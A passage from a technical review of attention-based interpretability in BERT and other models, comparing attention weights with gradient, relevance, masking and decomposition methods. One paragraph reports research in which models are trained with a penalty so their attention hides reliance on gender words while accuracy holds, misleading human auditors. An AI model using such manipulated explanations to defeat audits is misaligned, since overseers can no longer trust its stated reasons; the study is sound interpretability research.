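Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard. They asked only whether the weights rank the attention layer's input vectors by importance, leaving aside how the model turns words into those vectors. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

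Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. However, in recurrent models that attend over the sentences of a document, neither removal changed the prediction in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention until the prediction changed, and repeated this in order of gradient. If attention ranked importance well, no other order should change the prediction with far fewer removals. In each of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. A convolutional encoder mixes each word only with its near neighbours. In models with no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that mixing causes the problem.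 Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting that no model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked them separately for each text, whereas a trained network computes its weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of its parameters. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the demand that an explanation be unique, since attention might offer one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

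"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, all using LSTMs. The simplest replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. On news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so learning the weights made little difference there, and they could explain little about the predictions. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trains the same model from different random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary by chance. On the diabetes notes, they varied considerably for negative cases, which makes the alternative weights found there less striking.

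The third test used the attention weights of a trained LSTM in a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal weights. The LSTM's weights therefore pick out words that help predict the label. The result is weaker evidence that the LSTM itself relied on those words, because a different network made the predictions.

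Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM to copy the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights placed on entirely different words. On IMDB, one such model had an average divergence of 0.615 and an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902. So a single trained model can have very different attention and predict equally well. But when the simple network was guided by this model's weights, its F1 was only 0.700. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that ordinary training produces more meaningful weights. The result also means that a model can predict well while its attention is on unhelpful words.

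They conclude that the answer depends on what an explanation is for. If it only has to be a plausible account that people find useful, it doesn't matter that other accounts exist, and the right test is to ask people. If it has to be faithful, they accept that Jain and Wallace's demand makes sense, and say their own results should give pause to anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention weights. On this view, Jain and Wallace's title is too sweeping, but their warning still applies to rationales used to debug or audit a model.

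Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, made the auditing problem concrete. They trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, with data in which gender was a useful clue. An LSTM was 96.4 per cent accurate with gender words such as "she" and "Mr", and 93.3 per cent accurate without them. It gave those words 50.3 per cent of its attention. They then retrained it with an extra penalty,

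$$-\lambda\log(1-a)$$

where *a* is the total attention on the forbidden words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Attention on gender words fell to 0.08 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. In a study with human participants, people who saw the manipulated attention believed that the models did not rely on gender.

The trick sometimes reduced accuracy. On a sentiment task where every word of the review was forbidden and only an unrelated sentence was permitted, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 60.6 per cent. The experiments also involve deliberate deception, so they don't show that attention misleads in models nobody has tampered with. But an auditor who has only the attention weights cannot tell whether a model has been tampered with.

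According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods already exist to measure a word's importance. This is a strong objection if the goal is only to get a rationale, since gradients and deletion measure effects on the output and attention does not. Bibal and colleagues (2022) reviewed the debate and, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), think that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

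### What carries over to BERT

Only one of the four experimental studies in the dispute, by Pruthi and colleagues, tested BERT. Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used mainly recurrent networks, with simpler models for comparison. Serrano and Smith say that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently. So the correlations and error rates from 2019 are not estimates for BERT.

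The reason for the poor results probably does apply to BERT. Attention agreed with other measures when no earlier layer had mixed information between words, and much less when a recurrent network had done so. By BERT's last layer, eleven rounds of self-attention have mixed that information. The low correlations that Abnar and Zuidema found for DistilBERT fit this explanation, but one small experiment is weak evidence.

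The experiments that swap weights are harder to apply to BERT. In the recurrent models, attention is the last step before the output, so a researcher can replace the weights and leave everything else unchanged. In BERT, changing the weights in layer 3 changes the hidden vectors, and therefore the attention weights in the nine layers that follow. Setting a word's weight to zero in one layer doesn't remove the word either, because the residual connection preserves its vector for later layers. Equal weights also test something different in BERT. In an LSTM classifier, the recurrent network has already combined the words, so the classifier can work without learned attention. In BERT, information from a word can reach [CLS] only through self-attention, but this doesn't mean that the size of a weight measures how much the word mattered.

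Pruthi and colleagues had to adapt their method for the same reason. If "she" could pass information to neighbouring words, [CLS] could pick it up from them while giving "she" itself no attention. So they blocked attention between the forbidden words (here, gender words) and all other words in every layer, and let only [CLS] attend to both groups. Then they penalised the attention from [CLS] to the forbidden words, measured either as the average over the heads or in the head that attended to them most. They report large reductions in this attention for most of their tasks and models. Where information could not leak to neighbours, the models tended to make the vectors of the forbidden words larger, so that even a tiny attention weight had an effect. An ordinary BERT has no such blocks, so it has more ways to use a word while giving it little attention.

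### How attention compares with other token scores

ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, measures both properties that the dispute had conflated. Besides the models that make a hard selection, they trained one classifier per dataset and scored its input tokens by attention, by gradient and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Each cell in the table gives the AUPRC, then comprehensiveness, then sufficiency (lower is better). The last two are averaged over several rationale lengths.

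| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 / −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.016 / 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.014 / 0.006 / −0.128 | 0.014 / −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 / 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.072 / 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.073 / 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.074 / 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 / 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.385 / 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.280 / 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.259 / 0.058 / 0.330 |
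| FEVER | 0.235 / 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.232 / 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.291 / 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.244 / 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 / 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.224 / 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.208 / 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.186 / 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 / 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.585 / 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.544 / 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.594 / 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 / 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.416 / 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.513 / 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.357 / 0.081 / 0.487 |

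Plausibility and faithfulness diverge most clearly on Movie Reviews. Attention agrees best with the human rationales, with an AUPRC of 0.417 compared with 0.280 for LIME. But removing the words that LIME ranks highest lowers the predicted probability by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for the words that attention ranks highest. DeYoung and colleagues interpret the table as a whole as a sign that attention may be plausible without being faithful.

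The evidence consistently counts against the faithfulness of attention weights. Attention has lower comprehensiveness than both gradients and LIME on all seven datasets, and on FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E it is less than 0.01 above a random ordering. On e-SNLI, its sufficiency is worse than random. The comparison may slightly favor LIME, since both LIME and the measure work by removing words, but gradients score higher than attention on comprehensiveness without that advantage.

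The evidence that attention weights are plausible rationales is less consistent. LIME also has a higher AUPRC than attention on FEVER and e-SNLI, and attention scores slightly below random on FEVER. On CoS-E, attention beats random by only 0.012.

The two largest margins, on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, look suspicious because tied scores could produce similar values. If a method gave every token the same score, its precision-recall curve would have just two points, with a precision of 1 at zero recall and a precision equal to the share of marked tokens at full recall. Software that joins the points with a straight line would report the average of the two precisions. Judging by the random scores, people marked about 1.4 per cent of the tokens in Evidence Inference and 7.4 per cent in BoolQ, so tied scores would give about 0.51 and 0.54, close to the published 0.506 and 0.525. This doesn't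 prove that the scores were tied, but the published values are weak evidence that attention found what the annotators marked, especially as both classifiers were poor at their tasks.

The attention weights in the table come from a separate attention layer on top of the LSTM that DeYoung and colleagues placed above BERT or, for Evidence Inference and BoolQ, above older word vectors. The table therefore gives some evidence about attention over heavily mixed vectors, much like the 2019 studies, but it doesn't test the 144 attention grids inside BERT.

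Eggen and colleagues did test those, on BERT classifiers for sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full reviews (IMDB) and news topics (AG News). Each cell in the table below gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency. The numbers are not comparable with ERASER's because Eggen and colleagues replaced words with a mask token instead of deleting them and used different rationale lengths. Both [CLS] rows average over all layers and heads, not only the last layer.

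| Token scores | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 / 0.279 | 0.039 / 0.302 | 0.020 / 0.296 |
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.133 / 0.237 | 0.087 / 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 / 0.191 | 0.115 / 0.229 | 0.086 / 0.201 |
| Attention × gradient from [CLS] | 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.144 / 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 / 0.149 | 0.178 / 0.179 | 0.163 / 0.160 |

Plain attention from [CLS] is clearly better than random here, so BERT's attention weights carry some information about what the classifier relied on. But it is much worse than SHAP, which directly measures the effect of hiding words. Multiplying attention by the gradient closes most of the gap. On SST-2, attention times gradient and SHAP are within each other's margin of error. On IMDB, attention times gradient has higher comprehensiveness but worse sufficiency. It also takes much less compute than SHAP.

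Eggen and colleagues present the [CLS] method as a Shapley value, but its ranking is just attention times gradient. Its lead over Grad-SAM must come mainly from using only the [CLS] row of the attention matrix, while Grad-SAM uses the whole matrix. This makes sense for a classifier that predicts from [CLS] alone. The versions based on pairs of words, which leave out [CLS], were also worse on comprehensiveness.

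It is unclear how much the attention weights contribute to the product, because Eggen and colleagues did not test the gradients alone. Serrano and Smith did, in recurrent and convolutional models, and found that ranking by gradient worked nearly as well as ranking by gradient times attention, and that both worked far better than ranking by attention alone. If the same is true of BERT, the product's advantage over attention comes mostly from the gradient.

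## Does a token's vector still represent that token in the deeper layers?

In BERT's last layer, a large attention weight on "plot" may reflect "superb" instead, because each hidden vector already combines information from several tokens. How much this matters depends on the extent of the mixing. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether a hidden vector still identifies the token it started from, and separately measured how much that token contributes to the vector.

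### Recovering a token from its hidden vector

For the first test, they ran pre-trained BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset. For each layer, they trained a function to turn the hidden vector at a position back into the input vector there. They then picked the token in the same text whose input vector was closest to the result. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so a random guess would be right about 1.7 per cent of the time. With closeness measured by the angle between vectors, a linear function recovered 93 per cent of the tokens from the last layer.

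However, the way BERT encodes a token's identity changes across layers. When no trained function was used, hidden vectors stayed close to their own input vectors up to layer 4, and the recovery rate then fell steadily. A function trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70 per cent of the tokens in layers 11 and 12.

The 93 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because picking "plot" out of 58 candidates is much easier than picking it out of a vocabulary of 30,000. The input vector also includes the position, so the function might succeed by using the token's position. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, but what remains may be enough to tell 58 positions apart.

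Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) give an example of the harder task in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*. They ran a film review containing the word "ashamed" through a BERT classifier fine-tuned on such reviews and, after each layer, searched the whole vocabulary for the entries nearest that word's vector. Up to layer 9, the nearest entry was "ashamed" itself, usually followed by words like "embarrassed" and "shame". From layer 10, the nearest entry was [SEP], and after layer 12 the next four were "2005", "courses", "1985" and "productive". The example covers only one word, and the lookup used no trained function, so it doesn't contradict the 93 per cent. We might expect this result from a classifier that predicts from [CLS] alone, since fine-tuning doesn't require the last vector at "ashamed" to resemble the word.

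### How much of the vector comes from its own token

A vector can identify its token and still consist mostly of other things. To measure the mixture, Brunner and colleagues used gradients of the hidden vectors themselves, where most gradient methods use the model's output. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the input vector at position *i* and *e<sub>j</sub>* the hidden vector at position *j* after some layer. The share of token *i* in that vector is

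$$c_{ij}=\frac{\lVert\partial e_j/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\partial e_j/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for size. The numerator measures how strongly *e<sub>j</sub>* would respond to a small change in token *i*, and the denominator adds up the same quantity for every token in the text.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
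|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After one layer, less than a third of the typical vector's sensitivity is to its own token, and by the last layer that share falls to about a tenth. This is still about six times what each token would get if sensitivity were split equally among 58 tokens, and in 70 per cent of cases no other token has a larger share. So a weight on "plot" in layer 12 probably does reflect "plot" more than any other single word, but it reflects the other words combined much more.

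The nearest neighbours contribute the most to the mixing at every depth, although distant tokens contribute more in later layers than in earlier ones. In a nine-word review, those neighbours are most of the text. The vectors of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep more of the original token's information than those of determiners, prepositions and pronouns, so attention to "superb" is somewhat safer to interpret than attention to "is".

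These shares measure how sensitive a vector is to each input token, not how much information it keeps about that token. They are computed from the sizes of gradients, which are never negative, so many small influences that would cancel one another still add to the denominator. A share of 10.7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the vector has lost nine tenths of the information about its word.

Conti and colleagues studied mixing in their film-review classifier by replacing single tokens with their closest substitutes in 500 reviews. The distance between the original and altered hidden states grew with depth, except in the last layer. They conclude that the early layers are a better basis for explanations. But growing distances could also mean that later vectors are longer or that the network amplifies small differences. Early layers are also far from the prediction, with eleven layers of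 computation between it and layer 1's attention to words. Layer 12 is next to the prediction, but its attention no longer applies to separate words. Attention rollout attempted to connect the later layers to the input words using only the attention weights.

### Different weights, same output

Even if every vector still represented its own token, the attention weights would pose another problem, because in a long text a head can produce exactly the same output with different weights.

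Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose a head's value vectors contain one number each instead of 64, and the values are 1 for "plot", 2 for "acting" and 3 for "superb". With weights of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, the head outputs 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. With weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, it outputs 0.45 + 0.2 + 1.35, which is also 2. "Acting" has gone from the most attended word to the least, but the change cannot affect any later part of the network because the head's output is the same.

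Brunner and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in BERT. They make the argument for one head and a text of *n* positions.

1. The head's output at one position is *aT*. Here *a* is the row of *n* attention weights, and *T* is a matrix with one row per position, containing that position's value vector after the head's part of the layer's output matrix has transformed it.
2. Each row of *T* has 768 numbers, but the head computed them from a value vector of only 64. So at most 64 rows can be independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.
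3. If *n* is greater than 64, some rows must be weighted sums of others. There are then lists *u* of *n* numbers, not all zero, for which *uT* = 0. These lists make up the null space of *T*, which has at least *n* − 64 dimensions.
4. Adding such a list to the weights leaves the output unchanged, because (*a* + *u*)*T* = *aT* + 0.
5. The new weights must also add up to 1, so the entries of *u* must add up to 0. This removes at most one dimension and leaves *n* − 65.
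6. No weight may be negative. Softmax makes every weight in *a* greater than zero, so it is enough to shrink *u* until none of its entries pushes a weight below zero.

In the small example, *u* is (0.25, −0.50, 0.25). A text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 dimensions from which to choose *u*, and one of 512 leaves at least 447. The short review has only eleven positions, which leaves none, so the argument applies to full film reviews but not to this one or to most single sentences. There may also be little room to change the weights when a head puts nearly all its weight on one position.

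Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that this proof ignores how the head computes its weights. The weights come from queries and keys, which also have 64 numbers each, so the grid of dot products before the softmax can have at most 64 independent rows. Taking the logarithms of a set of weights shows what grid would have produced them. They trained a one-layer Transformer on film reviews, sampled reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long, and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each. Every alternative needed a grid with more independent rows than the head allows, so no queries and keys could have produced it.

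This weakens the proof but doesn't overturn it. Random construction failed to find an attainable alternative, but one may still exist, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still regard the weights as prone to being non-unique. Their objection is also weaker in the last layer of a classifier, where only the [CLS] row affects the label. The limit applies to the whole grid, so if the other rows can be anything, a grid can match any single row and stay within the limit.

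They also propose fixing this by giving each head value vectors as long as the hidden vectors and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them. In their one-layer models, this removed the null space for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of 64 numbers, the altered models were more accurate than the standard ones on all ten classification datasets, perhaps because they had more parameters. They did not test whether the resulting weights were better explanations.

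BERT's attention weights aren't arbitrary, because the trained model computes one set for a given text. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar argument about recurrent models. But other weights can produce the same output, and this non-uniqueness means that part of each row of weights has no effect on the head's output. Brunner and colleagues subtract this part, which lies in the null space, and call the remainder effective attention. Effective attention weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. For passages of up to 64 tokens, effective attention equals ordinary attention, and beyond that the correlation between the two falls as the passage gets longer. Much of the subtracted part is attention to [SEP].

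### Why so much attention goes to [SEP]

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) examined all 144 attention heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Most passages were 128 tokens long and contained two [SEP] tokens, which would receive about 1/64 of the attention if BERT spread it evenly. In layers 6 to 10, the [SEP] tokens received more than half. Heads in the early layers often attended to [CLS] instead, and those in the deepest layers to full stops and commas.

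Clark and colleagues think that heads attend to [SEP] when their usual function does not apply. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. They consider this more likely than [SEP] collecting a summary of the text for other positions to use, because [SEP] should then attend widely, and more than 90 per cent of its attention went to itself and the other [SEP]. Gradients also support their explanation, since they indicate that from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to [SEP] would barely have changed BERT's predictions of hidden words.

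How can a position with half the attention have so little effect? Attention adds up weighted vectors, so the size of what a position adds depends on the length of its vector as well as on its weight. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 1 adds one of length 0.2, more than three times as much. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore write a head's output at position *i* as

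$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where *α<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention weight, *x<sub>j</sub>* is now the vector entering the layer at position *j*, and *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) is that vector after the value and output matrices have transformed it, which makes it the same as row *j* of *T*. In place of *α<sub>ij</sub>*, they measure the length of the whole product, ‖*α<sub>ij</sub>f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*)‖.

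On nearly the same Wikipedia passages, the length of *f*(*x*) was small for [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation, despite their large attention weights. For [SEP], the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to give it the shortest vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Length therefore doesn't systematically offset weight for the words that could appear in a rationale, although it still varies by about 22 per cent of its average in a typical head. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity, whereas attention weights were almost unrelated to rarity. Ranking words by weight times length, instead of weight alone, would therefore move common words such as "the" and "is" down the list.

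The heavy attention to [SEP] can also make ordinary attention scores misleading if [SEP] is dropped from each head separately. If a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.90, "superb" 0.06 and "thin" 0.04, dropping [SEP] and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 raises "superb" to 0.60. A head that was doing almost nothing then appears to pick out the key word. Averaging the heads before dropping [SEP] avoids this. A separate weakness is that the last layer's [CLS] row is very broad in pre-trained BERT. Clark and colleagues found that its average entropy equals that of even attention over about 49 tokens. Fine-tuning may sharpen it.

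Both studies used BERT without fine-tuning, and neither tested its scores as rationales for a classifier. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, adds that most of the important attention heads are not even potentially interpretable when the lengths are taken into account. It also questions studying attention between words while ignoring the special tokens, because their function is still poorly understood.

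### Tracing contributions through all the layers

The length of *α<sub>ij</sub>f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) corrects the attention weights within one head, but *x<sub>j</sub>* still mixes information from several tokens. To measure how much each input word contributes, a method has to trace contributions through every component of every layer.

In principle, tracking each token's contribution means storing every hidden vector as a sum of parts, one per input token. Most of BERT's operations preserve such a sum. Self-attention only multiplies the parts and adds them up if the attention weights are held fixed, and a residual connection adds the parts from two sources. Layer normalisation can treat each part separately if its divisor is also held fixed. The feed-forward layer doesn't preserve the sum, because applying its activation function, GELU, to each part and adding the results doesn't generally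 give the same answer as applying it to the total. Suppose that "superb" contributes 2 to one of GELU's inputs and "thin" contributes −2. GELU gives 1.95 for 2 and −0.05 for −2, which add up to 1.90. But the actual input is 0, for which GELU gives 0.

GlobEnc (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues) and ALTI (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà), both published in 2022, deal with this in different ways for encoders like BERT. GlobEnc extends the length-based approach to both residual connections and both layer normalisations, but leaves out the feed-forward computation. It then multiplies the matrices across layers, as rollout does with attention. ALTI covers self-attention, the residual connection around it and the normalisation that follows. It measures how close a token's contribution is to the output vector, rather than how long the contribution is, and also multiplies across layers. Both methods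 reduce each layer's vectors to single positive numbers before multiplying, so two contributions that would cancel in a later layer no longer can.

DecompX (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps the parts as vectors all the way through. At the feed-forward layer, it multiplies every part by the ratio of GELU's output to its input. The parts then add up to the right total, though a proportional split is only one way to divide it. DecompX also carries the parts through the classifier's final matrix, so each token gets a positive or negative score for each class. It is the only one of the three that could show "thin" counting against the positive label.

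### Contribution Weights

A more recent proposal returns to a single layer and adds the direction of each vector, which length ignores. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each token's weighted vector extends in the direction of the layer's attention output, as a share of that output's length. If *o<sub>i</sub>* is the output at position *i*, added up over all the heads, the contribution of token *j* through one head is

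$$c_{ij}=\frac{o_i\cdot\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}=\alpha_{ij}\times\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\times\cos(o_i,f(x_j))$$

The three factors in a token's contribution are the attention weight, the relative length of the vector and how closely the vector's direction matches the output's. The contributions add up to 1 over all heads and tokens, and a token whose vector opposes the output has a negative contribution.

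Suppose there is one head, and the weighted vectors are (0.8, 0.3) for "superb", (−0.4, 0) for "thin" and (0.1, −0.3) for "acting". Their sum is (0.5, 0), and the contributions are 1.6, −0.8 and 0.2. The vectors' lengths, 0.85 for "superb" and 0.40 for "thin", wouldn't show that "thin" opposes the output. According to Cunningham and Cirone, ALTI's distances have a similar weakness because they don't distinguish vectors that reinforce the output from vectors that oppose it. A negative contribution means only that the token opposes this layer's output, not that it counts against the label.

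Cunningham and Cirone tested the scores on four decoder models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems and educational web pages. They ranked tokens by their average contribution to later positions, then set the transformed value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer. They measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gives the actual text a lower probability. On the mathematics problems, removing the tokens with the highest contribution weights raised perplexity more than removing those ranked highest by attention or by attention times length, for every model and removal rate. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens raised it less. The methods ranked in broadly the same order on the web pages, with a partial exception for DeepSeek-7B. LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on several question-answering and language tasks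 at higher removal rates. These results are published only as curves.

Cunningham and Cirone's main comparison depends on never removing the first token or others with nearly parallel vectors. In decoders, the first token attracts heavy attention, much as [SEP] does in BERT. When they lifted this restriction, removing the tokens that attention ranked highest made the models collapse immediately. Under comprehensiveness, that would normally count in attention's favour. The restriction is reasonable for rationales, which cannot contain special tokens anyway, but the result then applies only to the ranking of ordinary words. The test may also favour the method, because it removes the same value vectors that the formula measures.

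In the LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, the first token received 63 per cent of the attention and made 24 per cent of the contribution. The paper reports 71 and 14 per cent for both the 3-billion and 8-billion versions, but their rows are identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The first token also seems to have a function. Its value vectors point slightly away from those of other tokens, and shrinking them to zero in LLaMA-3.1-8B raised perplexity. Cunningham and Cirone infer that the first token cancels the noise that many small attention weights would otherwise add. Whether [SEP] does the same in BERT is unknown, but the finding is a reason not to assume that such tokens have no function.

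For tokens after the first in LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explain 45 per cent of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying attention by length raises this to 58 per cent, and multiplying it by direction instead raises it to 83 per cent. This suggests that correcting for length alone misses most of the difference between attention and contribution weights. These figures are not evidence of faithfulness, because they only describe the formula's own factors.

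The table compares what the methods cover.

| Method | Vector length | Direction | Residual connections | Layer normalisation | Feed-forward layer | Several layers | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | no | no | fixed at one half | no | no | yes | no |
| Length of weighted vectors | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| GlobEnc | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
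| ALTI | yes | partly | the first | the first | no | yes | no |
| DecompX | yes | yes | yes | yes | approximated | yes | yes |
| Contribution Weights | yes | yes | no | only before attention | no | no | no |

In theory, DecompX is the most complete of these methods for a BERT classifier. Contribution Weights could in principle apply to encoders, but Cunningham and Cirone tested it only on decoders. It would also need a way to combine layers before it could produce a rationale for a whole model.

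All six methods treat the attention weights as fixed and leave out how the words determined them. For example, "but" might add almost nothing directly to any vector, yet change the queries and keys so that [CLS] attends to "superb" instead of "thin". Deleting "but" would then change the prediction, yet all six methods would attribute the prediction to "superb".

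## How do gradients, relevance propagation and masking score the same tokens?

Gradients and deletion measure how the classifier's output responds to a word through every path in the network, including the word's effect on the attention weights. But they can give the same word very different scores.

A toy classifier helps to compare them. Suppose its output for "positive" depends on only two words of the review, "acting" and "superb", and either one is enough. Let *a* be 1 if "acting" is present and 0 if it is absent, let *b* do the same for "superb", and let

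$$f=a+b-ab$$

The output is 1 if the review contains at least one of the two words, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, a score of 0.5 for each seems reasonable, but several methods assign other scores.

### Gradients and the choice of baseline

Gradient times input is the cheapest method. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is a token's input vector and *f* is the output for the predicted class, usually before the final softmax, the token's score is

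$$s_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The dot product adds up 768 products in BERT-base. For an invented example with two-number vectors, suppose "superb" is (0.5, −0.2) with gradient (1.0, −0.5), and "thin" is (0.4, 0.2) with gradient (−0.6, 0.2). Then "superb" scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.60 and "thin" scores −0.24 + 0.04 = −0.20. Saliency, an older variant, uses only the length of the gradient, which is 1.12 for "superb" and 0.63 for "thin", so it can't show that "thin" counts against the label. Both methods need one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is.

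Gradients can miss important words because they describe only the effect of very small changes. In the toy classifier, the gradient for *a* is 1 − *b*, which is 0 when "superb" is present. Gradient times input therefore gives both words a score of 0, although removing both would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging gradients along a straight line from an uninformative baseline *x*′ to the real input:

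$$s_i=(x_i-x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

If the baseline sets *a* and *b* to 0, the gradient for each word falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the line and averages 0.5, so each word scores 0.5. The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a fixed number of points. Brinner and Zarrieß used 50 points in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, which requires about 50 forward and 50 backward passes per text.

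Because of completeness, the baseline determines what the scores explain. Suppose *f*, the probability of "positive", is 0.90 for the review, 0.50 for one baseline and 0.20 for another. The word scores then sum to 0.40 with the first baseline and 0.70 with the second.

No baseline for text is obviously neutral. Chrysostomou and Aletras use vectors of zeros, which correspond to no token that BERT has processed. Brinner and Zarrieß use [PAD], the token that fills short texts up to a common length, and argue that BERT learns to treat it as uninformative because it appears regardless of content. But common BERT software blocks attention to [PAD], which gives the classifier no reason to learn anything about that vector. BERT sees [MASK] in place of hidden words during pre-training, but fine-tuning texts don't normally contain it. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020),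 De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found no clear pattern in the Integrated Gradients scores for a question-answering example and suspected the zero baseline. They call the choice of baseline an open problem.

### LIME and Shapley sampling

Other methods need no gradients because they only run the classifier on altered copies of the text. The simplest, leave-one-out, gives both words in the toy classifier a score of 0 because the output stays at 1 when either word is removed.

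LIME removes several words at once. Each copy has a list *z* with a 1 for every word kept and a 0 for every word removed. LIME then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs by choosing weights *w* that minimise

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Bigl(f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2$$

where π(*z*) gives more importance to copies that are close to the original. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the score of word *i*. If all four possible copies in the toy example count equally, each word gets 0.5. But if π strongly favours copies with few words removed, both scores approach 0, because those copies all have an output of 1. LIME's scores therefore depend on which copies count as close.

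The scores also depend on how many copies LIME makes. Brinner and Zarrieß used 50, which is enough to fit the ten weights for a nine-word review. A 500-word review has 501 weights, so 50 outputs can't determine them without a further constraint. Brinner and Zarrieß removed words in short runs, partly to get smoother scores.

The formula for a word's Shapley value, its average effect on the groups it could join, is

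$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* words and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the words in *S* are present. The formula gives the average change in output when word *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one by one. In the toy classifier, whichever word is added first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each averages 0.5.

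Calculating exact Shapley values takes 2⁹ = 512 runs for nine words and more than a million for 20 words. Shapley sampling therefore uses a limited number of random orders. With the 25 orders that Brinner and Zarrieß used, nine words take about 225 runs and 500 words take about 12,500.

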